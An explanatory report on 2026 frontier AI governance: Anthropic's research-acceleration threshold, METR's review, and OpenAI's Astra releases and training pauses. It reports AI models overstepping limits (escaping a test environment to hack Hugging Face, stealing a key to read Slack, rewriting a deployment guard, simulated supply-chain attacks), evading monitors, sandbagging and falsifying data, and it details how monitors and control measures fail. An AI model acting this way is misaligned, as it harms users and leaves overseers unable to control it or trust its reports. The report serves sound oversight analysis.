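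Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary coding work more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after what Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* called an 18-day standoff.

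Amodei did not object in principle to such a power. His essay that same month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a release after tests by a qualified third party, with protections against arbitrary decisions. The June order came without a public test or a stated standard, so Anthropic could consistently support the power and object to this use of it. The order worked only because Anthropic had not published the weights of either model.

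Anthropic continued to limit access after the emergency that had prompted the limits was over. In October it replaced the original arrangement with three tiers for security professionals, who apply for the tier that suits their work and get models with fewer blocks. Glasswing's members moved into a tier called Specialized Access, and Anthropic said the tiers would also cover its future models.

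## Anthropic judges whether its models speed up AI research, 2025 to 2026

While Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, its researchers kept using the model in their work. Anthropic's policy has a separate capability threshold for this kind of use. The threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, because models that speed up AI research could lead to much more dangerous models before anyone has prepared for them. In September 2026 Anthropic found that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling of that pace. Six weeks later METR, which had spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data, published estimates that put this finding in doubt.

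### How the threshold changed

In early 2025 Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that Anthropic would add new security protections if a model reached either threshold, much as it would for a model that could help a state build biological weapons.

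The policy defined the higher threshold in terms of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Anthropic estimated that such power had grown about 35-fold a year from early 2018 to early 2024. A dramatic acceleration meant two years of that growth in one year, or 35 × 35, which the company rounded to 1,000-fold.

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was asking whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, again meaning two years' progress in one. This is much harder to answer than whether a model can do a junior researcher's job, which testers can check by giving the model a junior researcher's tasks. Showing that AI has doubled a company's pace requires estimating how fast the company would have moved without AI, and nobody can observe that.

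A company could also double its pace without a model that can replace anyone, if its models make existing researchers much faster. METR (2026) raised this point in May, objecting that the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers from its models, overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI research was fully automated. A doubling is also far below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, which requires roughly a fivefold speed-up over 2024.

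### When the tests stopped helping

Anthropic had tested for these abilities by giving models self-contained engineering tasks and comparing the results with a skilled person's. In one test, the model had to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Anthropic estimated that a person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, made it about 16 times as fast.

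Anthropic could use such tests to rule out a research speedup only when a model failed them, because a model that passed might still be poor at choosing what to study or noticing that an experiment had gone wrong. Once every new model passed, Anthropic could no longer use the tests to judge whether a model had reached the threshold. In a thread quoted by wunan on LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk of METR pointed out that all the AI research tests for Opus 4.5 were close to their limit and that Anthropic had given very little evidence against an imminent acceleration.

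Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release that model in February 2026 but that its decision process was breaking down and might well give the wrong answer for Opus 5. By August, the best task-based tests had saturated. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence.

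### What Anthropic asked its staff

As the tests lost their value, Anthropic relied more on surveying its employees. For the Opus 4.5 system card, it surveyed 18 of them, most of whom were among the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. It asked how much more productive the model made them and whether the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. Half said the model at least doubled their output. None thought it could fully automate the job, although two described it as close to a replacement for a junior researcher, with important limitations.

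Anthropic asked 16 employees how much Claude Opus 4.6 increased their productivity, and their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%. None thought that three months of work on better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

| Model | Date of answers | People asked | Reported output compared with working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18 | median 2 times, mean over 3 times |
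| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | median 2 times, mean 2.5 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | not stated | about 4 times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | mid-2026 | not stated | about 6 times |
| Newest internal model | October 2026 | not stated | about 12 times |

The last two figures come from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which reports that the October figure was double the one for Mythos 5. It came partly from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system.

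The mean gain fell between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although the newer model was stronger. In samples this small, a few very high answers can raise the mean a lot. If one person gave the 700% answer in the Opus 4.6 survey, leaving that person out would lower the mean gain from 152% to about 115%. A unanimous "no" from 18 people is also limited evidence. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, all 18 could plausibly have said "no" while as many as 15% of its staff disagreed.

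METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers. It also found that Anthropic's summary of the survey in the February Risk Report had counted one missing answer as a "no". In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR no longer had any complaints about how Anthropic presented the evidence. But it considered the evidence in the original report insufficient, and would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on that evidence alone.

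### Why people misjudge their own speed

The employees in these surveys were judging their employer's product, and Anthropic chose many of them because they used it heavily. Both facts probably raised their productivity estimates. On the question of replacement, they may have leaned towards "no", because a "yes" could have brought burdensome protections and delayed their company's launch. Honest employees with no such motive can also be badly wrong.

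METR had shown this in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards the programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

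That trial used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its result is a poor guide to the effect of 2026 models. When METR tried to repeat the measurement, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were keeping some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR (2026) therefore concluded that its newer estimate was probably a lower bound on the real benefit. The old trial shows that people can misjudge their speed by about 40 percentage points, but not that AI still slows anyone down.

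Even people who work faster with AI may produce less extra value than their speed suggests. They use AI for tasks it does quickly but that they would otherwise have skipped, such as making a polished chart for an internal meeting. METR (2026) gave this as a reason to think that measures of speed overstate how much more employees contribute to AI research, although AI can also make some more valuable work possible for the first time.

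### From faster employees to faster progress

Suppose a share *f* of the work needed for progress speeds up by a factor *s*, while the rest takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is then

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If *s* is 12, the company's overall pace doubles when *f* is about 55%. The rest might be time spent waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what their results mean. A twelvefold gain for individuals could therefore be real and still only double the company's pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the Slack polls very weak evidence for this reason, and because staff had put little effort into their answers.

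The amount of code written can be counted directly, without relying on anyone's memory or estimates. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. This doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job and people write more code when it takes less effort. Even so, when METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) analyzed the increase, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output.

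Kwa's result depends on a line of code in 2026 being as good and as concise as one written before 2025. Models often write longer code than people do, which would make the true gain smaller than he estimated. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Kwa notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far it had automated its own AI research. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used Claude models to make the ratings, so any tendency to overrate their own contribution would raise the figure.

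The index measures the share of work Claude leads, not the speed of research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the formula above would give an overall speed-up of about 1.35 times. The pace would double if Claude made every researcher twice as fast but led nothing, yet the index would be zero. A rising share matters more for what comes later, because a company that lets a model direct its research depends less on human time and has fewer chances to notice if the model is doing something wrong.

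Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The two published figures can support very different forecasts for February 2027. A straight line through them reaches about 50%, while a logistic curve, which rises quickly in the middle and levels off near 100%, reaches at least 92%.

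METR's review gives some reason to doubt the faster forecasts. According to Infobae, people at Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting researchers, not by working fully autonomously. METR also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon become more important, so people's leading role in 2026 doesn't rule out rapid automation in 2027.

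### METR's review of internal data

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, measures of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, staff surveys by team and internal documents about research AI had done by itself. They also held about 15 interviews. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but the companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

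METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

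The most exact figure in the public report comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the company's models had climbed this scale 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had put the figure at about 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that were not yet public, three of which Anthropic had finished training between July and October.

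Those internal models make it very hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz notes that one could still argue this from the released models alone. The internal models also show a weakness in judging the threshold in system cards. A developer writes system cards for the models it sells, but its pace depends on the best model its researchers have.

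METR listed several ways in which its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which models tend to improve fastest, so it may exaggerate the overall gain. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the rate METR measured for that period, the acceleration on the index would be about 1.6 times instead of 1.9. But further automation of research could speed up progress again. METR saw no major obstacle to this in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the obstacles changed several times during the review.

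Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify. He argued, in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, that the details were commercially sensitive and could serve as a "roadmap" for others who wanted to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold a training method, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement about the most important question in the report. METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions, including ones that were awkward for a company about to sell shares to the public.

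### Did Anthropic cross the threshold?

The 2026 figures look contradictory until one asks what each of them measures.

| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automation index, August | Share of AI research that Claude leads under supervision | 26% |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, August | Pace of research compared with having no AI | significantly faster, less than 2 times |
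| Opus 5.5 system card, September | Whether AI has caused a sustained doubling | no; speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| METR's review, November | Growth in ability compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times |

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic's August position. METR, which read both the public Risk Report and a private version, said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Mowshowitz reports a September figure of at least 1.5 times, so the acceleration could still be a doubling.

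METR's doubling compares the present pace with the past, while Anthropic's test counts only the speedup that AI caused. METR's estimate of AI's share allows a rough conversion. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2 times the old one. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives an AI speedup of about 1.7, short of the doubling in Anthropic's test.

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Pace now without AI, if AI caused 80% of the increase | Speed-up due to AI |
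|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

The conversion assumes that AI gave no help in the earlier period, but Anthropic's researchers were already using Claude by then. If Claude had already made them 25% faster, METR's central estimate would give a speed-up due to AI of exactly two. Anthropic could therefore have been on either side of the threshold in October, depending on small changes in the assumptions. The threshold also requires the speed-up to be "sustained". AI's contribution had been growing through the year, so even if it had reached a doubling, it had probably done so only recently.

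Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to know by how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under the policy.

Anthropic's finding in September was defensible if it meant only that nobody had demonstrated a doubling in the speed of AI research. But the company had used a stricter rule for biological weapons in 2025, when it put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not show that the model was safely below the threshold. In the autumn of 2026, the plausible speedup in AI research ranged from 1.2 times to more than 2, so nobody could have shown that it was safely below the threshold either. The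 same rule would therefore have required Anthropic to act as though it had crossed the threshold.

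## OpenAI slows, releases and withholds its Astra models, 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a new model, GPT-6 Astra, as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model's hacking ability had reached Critical, the upper of OpenAI's two capability thresholds. This uncertainty was similar to Anthropic's about automated research. Less than four weeks later OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, but released it with new safeguards. By the end of September it had withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In both decisions, OpenAI considered how reliably the model kept to what its users had authorised, as well as its hacking ability.

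| Date in 2026 | Decisions about the Astra models | Decisions about training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | – | Shuts down a service used for training |
| 7 August | Says it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra | Pauses work on Astra that fails stricter security rules |
| 18 August | – | Announces a two-week pause and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | – | Restarts that run |
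| 1 September | Rates Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient | – |
| 3 September | Begins releasing Astra | – |
| 20 September | – | Pauses training again after a model reaches the internet |
| 28 September | Press reports that it is shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | – |
| 1 October | – | Resumes training |

### From doubt to a Critical rating

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company decided on 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it said so publicly the next day. This classification was precautionary, like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, but it took effect at an earlier stage because a Critical model needs safeguards during development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access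 to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything it did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would stay slow until the right safeguards were in place.

Further tests removed most of the doubt. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. They were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. It also broke through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system when experts directed it at them.

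Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reached a milder conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened ones. OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns hardened systems, so a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have cited this result and asked for more tests. OpenAI rightly relied on its own experts' successes instead, since a successful attack is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a failed one.

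### What the Hugging Face attack changed

In July, models that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Nobody had told the models to do this, so a model with strong hacking skills could evidently do damage from inside the company without a criminal's help. Astra wasn't involved, but the attack changed what OpenAI had to show before releasing Astra.

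OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using for customers at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. If so, customers' use of the models was better protected than OpenAI's own research. Before July, the company monitored the work it considered riskiest, which was its internal coding agents and frontier training runs, but not every test in which a model used tools.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees had emailed executives months earlier to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, but its account that no new security measures followed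 comes from anonymous workers. Employees also said that Altman isn't closely involved in security, although OpenAI's framework gives him or his delegate the final say over releases.

After the attack, OpenAI stopped much of its training and then let work resume in stages. It shut down the container service used for training on 20 July, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment, including some training of Astra, while it strengthened the barriers between its research systems and the internet. It did not start its largest planned run until 28 August. Meanwhile, it ran smaller training jobs, partly to collect evidence about how its models behaved before it scaled up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)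 says the company moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, and that a significant number of other jobs were still waiting in mid-August.

OpenAI did slow down, but the delay to the model itself was short. Astra reached its first customers 27 days after OpenAI said the model might be Critical. Anthropic took nine weeks to go from announcing Claude Mythos Preview to selling a model of the same class.

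### Why OpenAI thought it could release a Critical model

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model rated Critical if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. On 1 September the company announced its first Critical rating and its judgement that the model's safeguards were good enough. It made that judgement under the existing framework, although two weeks earlier it had said that it needed an approach that went further. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

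To guard against people using Astra to attack others, OpenAI limited the model's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained the model to refuse forbidden hacking requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to get past its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

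The failure rate in those tests fell from 41% to 8.5%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would still succeed at least once about 59% of the time. However, OpenAI had chosen unusually hard prompts. Refusals alone could not have justified the release, but OpenAI also has classifiers that block hacking requests and systems that look for abuse across a user's conversations.

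Astra might also exceed its instructions when working for an honest user. OpenAI's main protection against this is alignment training, and Astra did clearly better than Sol in the company's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated office work in which ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes easy. Astra did something unintended and harmful, such as making an unauthorised purchase, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. With a standard instruction about when to ask for approval, the rates were 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol. When the models met a barrier they should have respected, such as a denied login, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%.

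OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model complete the last step. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's (0.135%). These rates are low, but the total harm depends on how much people use the model. If people gave Astra more than about twice as many tasks as Sol, the monitor would flag more of Astra's responses in total.

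The second protection against the model's own actions is a monitoring system that runs whenever a customer's copy of Astra uses tools. OpenAI based it on its internal monitoring system. Like Anthropic's newest filters, that system uses checks on the model's internal activity that take little compute to identify what needs closer investigation. If the monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before continuing. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work.

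OpenAI says that monitoring customers' use has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. If this monitoring adds about 20% to compute, as the internal system does, that is far more than the 1% that Anthropic's filters add. But those filters don't have to follow an agent through hours of work to see whether it has gone too far.

The weakest part of OpenAI's case is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Monitors rely heavily on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Astra has more control over this text and is less likely to reveal misbehaviour in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI told it to, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. It can also do far more without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and most of these results come from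 tests in which OpenAI asked the model to be evasive. Even so, Astra is OpenAI's most capable model at hacking, and the company released it knowing that monitoring, its second line of defence, had become less reliable.

This also affects the evidence for better alignment, because the monitor that counted serious flags relied largely on the models' chains of thought. Some of Astra's improvement might therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed, but probably not all of it. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious cases, it would have to catch no more than about 42% of Astra's for Astra to be as bad. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues more bluntly that nobody can draw broad conclusions about a model's alignment from flag counts on everyday tasks, and it makes the same complaint about Anthropic.

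### Opposite results from two tests

The sharpest disagreement about Astra is over how it behaves in hard capture-the-flag exercises, where the flag is a hidden piece of text. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the exercises its agents had been working on when they attacked Hugging Face. It then planted a second flag in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. Sol seriously tried to capture this decoy in about 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

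AISI tested whether the models would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that others rely on. It reported on 28 September that Astra did this without being asked, and more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

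| | OpenAI's decoy test | AISI's supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The hardest ExploitGym tasks, some perhaps impossible | A difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts have failed |
| Temptation | A second flag in a nearby service | Internet access that seems to be on by accident |
| Environment | Test systems with two planted services | Other language models make up the results of every action |
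| Hacking safeguards | Off | Off |
| Sol's rate of unauthorised attacks | 56% | 6.3% |
| Astra's rate of unauthorised attacks | 0% | 29.2% |

Neither test estimates how often the public version of Astra misbehaves, because both left out safeguards that customers' requests have to pass through. But the missing safeguards can't explain why the two models' ranking reverses between the tests.

The wording of the limits matters a great deal in AISI's test. In results that OpenAI included in the system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. When they more explicitly ruled it out, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra therefore usually obeyed a written limit and was much worse at inferring one. (The first of these rates is 12%, well below the 29.2% in the later report. The difference is too large for chance if both figures come from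 several hundred runs, so AISI had probably changed the scenario or the way it counted.)

OpenAI's test also relied on an unwritten limit, but Astra inferred that one every time. One likely reason is that the decoy was closer to Astra's training. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks, and stealing a flag from the system that runs the test is a familiar kind of cheating, although the company says it didn't build training exercises to match the decoy test. Planting code in a distant software project is a less obvious violation, and Astra's training may have covered it less well.

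Astra's greater skill may explain another part of the gap between its rate and Sol's lower one. In AISI's simulations, Astra created fake identities and made honest contributions to a project to win its developers' trust before submitting malicious code. A weaker model with the same inclinations might never have attempted such a long plan. The gap is therefore only partly reassuring about Sol and doesn't prove that Astra is more willing to break rules.

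AISI was still investigating whether Astra knew that nothing was real. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that its targets are fake, AISI's result is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems. But models from other companies have wrongly described real systems as simulated just before attacking them, so a model's belief that its targets are fake does little to protect real systems. Astra also often asked the user for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

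AISI had seen something similar outside a simulation, in a hacking evaluation where it found 19 actions beyond the permitted limits across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had switched on live internet access so that agents could download tools, but had not told them how they were allowed to use it. That criticism of the instructions is fair, but agents will constantly meet the same kind of ambiguity in ordinary work, where few people write down everything an assistant mustn't do.

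Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest setting, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test in about half of all runs. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

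Finding no attacks in a test does not show that the true rate is zero. If OpenAI had run its decoy test 500 times without an attack, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. On 9 September the company added a warning to the system card that its tests could not establish that Astra would respect every restriction elsewhere. Its claim that Astra is its "most aligned model to date" may be true on average, but on AISI's evidence it is false for at least one dangerous situation.

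OpenAI had AISI's early results when it released Astra, since it published them in the system card. The release was still defensible for ordinary customers. Most of them can't use Astra for difficult hacking, where AISI found the problem, and their previous model was worse at respecting limits in everyday work. The release is harder to defend for the testers and security teams who get the advanced functions, because they will give Astra the same kind of task with fewer filters.

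### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed on the shelf

On the day AISI published its findings, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, which is the set of systems, data and actions that the user has allowed.

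Some of Astra's failures involved honest users making ordinary requests, so a filter designed to detect criminals would not have caught them. In OpenAI's replay of employees' tasks, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Another user asked Astra to deploy an urgent change from unreviewed code, and Astra rewrote the script meant to prevent such deployments.

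Most of the protections that made Astra releasable therefore help little with a model that too often goes beyond its instructions. Limiting hacking functions to trusted customers and training the model to refuse criminals don't stop it from doing more than a legitimate user asked. Monitoring can still catch the worst actions, but OpenAI already considered its monitors less reliable for models of this class, and a product that constantly has to interrupt its own work is of little use to customers. The remaining remedy is to change the model's behaviour through more training, which takes time.

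OpenAI also had less to lose by waiting. It could go on selling Astra, so delaying GPT-6.1 Astra meant forgoing only the difference between the two models. In September the alternative to Astra had been Sol, which did worse on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. Releasing Astra therefore replaced Sol with a model that overstepped less often but was better at hacking. The same argument would support releasing GPT-6.1 Astra only if it kept to its limits better than Astra did, and the reported test results suggest that it didn't.

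OpenAI had promised to slow or stop deploying systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and it did so here because its own test results were unfavourable. In November it still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back because it needed more time. Developers usually publish detailed test results when they release a model, so outsiders have much less evidence about the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra than about the decision to release Astra. Withholding a model also protects only the people who would have used it or encountered its agents. The summer's attack, for example, began in OpenAI's own research systems, before the public had access to anything.

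### The pause in September

By then OpenAI had paused training again, this time because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the pause to 2 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which gives 20 September. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, a Hebrew report that cites Fortune, also gives 20 September. The later date is almost certainly right, and NDTV may have left the zero off "20".

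Arutz Sheva reports that OpenAI's monitors detected the model's activity as it happened, but the automatic stop failed and engineers had to stop the run by hand. OpenAI had restarted its largest run 23 days earlier, after imposing new security requirements on its training systems, but those requirements had evidently left gaps.

This time OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and its own staff's use of its frontier models, and set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they had found and barred frontier models from the live internet during training. It said the agents had not found a route they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether a more determined attempt would succeed.

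Customers kept access to Astra while OpenAI paused the training of other models. On 29 September, in the middle of the pause, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about dots, a line of always-on agents that run on the model. Training a model carries different risks from selling one, even if selling Astra during the pause can look hypocritical. A model in training may not yet have learned to respect limits, and OpenAI has less evidence about how it behaves.

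### Safety cases before training continues

In late September OpenAI proposed a more lasting rule that would require a safety case before it could continue training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments for deployment and describes the debate about using them for frontier AI as still young. AISI's 2024 definition of a safety case already covered training as well as deployment.

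Training is the harder of the two to make a safety case for, because before continuing a run the developer must make a claim about versions of the model that don't exist yet, some of which may be much better at escaping. One solution would be to let each safety case expire. For example, the developer could approve training only until the model reaches a certain score on hacking tests, set with a safety margin, and then require a new argument with new evidence.

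A case for restarting in October might have rested on three claims: that the models could not reach the internet, that monitors would detect it if one did, and that staff could stop it in time. The attacks by OpenAI's own agents would be evidence on the first claim. The September incident supports the second but counts against the third until OpenAI can show that the automatic mechanism now works.

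The strength of such a case depends on how independently its safeguards fail. Suppose the isolation fails in one long run out of 100, and the monitors miss one escape in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, a model escapes unnoticed in one run out of 1,000. If the flaw that lets a model out also lets it hide from the monitors, the figure could be as high as one in 100.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Until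 someone outside the company does, readers of a safety case that depends on the repairs must rely on OpenAI's word that they work.

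## Anthropic delays a training run, November 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Nine months later it postponed a training run anyway, although no incident had forced it to. OpenAI's pauses that year followed break-outs by its own models, so Anthropic's delay is a clearer example of a company slowing down because of what it expects to happen.

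### The promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's responsible scaling policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't protect them to the standard their abilities required. The promise applied whatever other developers did. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relied more on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

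Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer study the strongest models. A company may also break an absolute promise when keeping it becomes difficult, so a weaker promise that it will keep could be more useful.

Companies may never meet the new condition. When several are within a few months of one another, each can truthfully say that its lead is too small to justify stopping, and all of them continue. Each company also judges the size of its own lead. By June Anthropic was offering to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept" in *Same Song, New Ticker*.

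### Three separate measures

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He described three delays, which some coverage conflated. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company was pausing the release of its latest model and would use the six weeks to build safeguards. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, distinguished the three delays, and the six weeks apply to only one of them.

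| Measure | Reason given | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model moved from November to January | Security of the weights and quality of alignment were below the standard Anthropic now wanted | At least six weeks |
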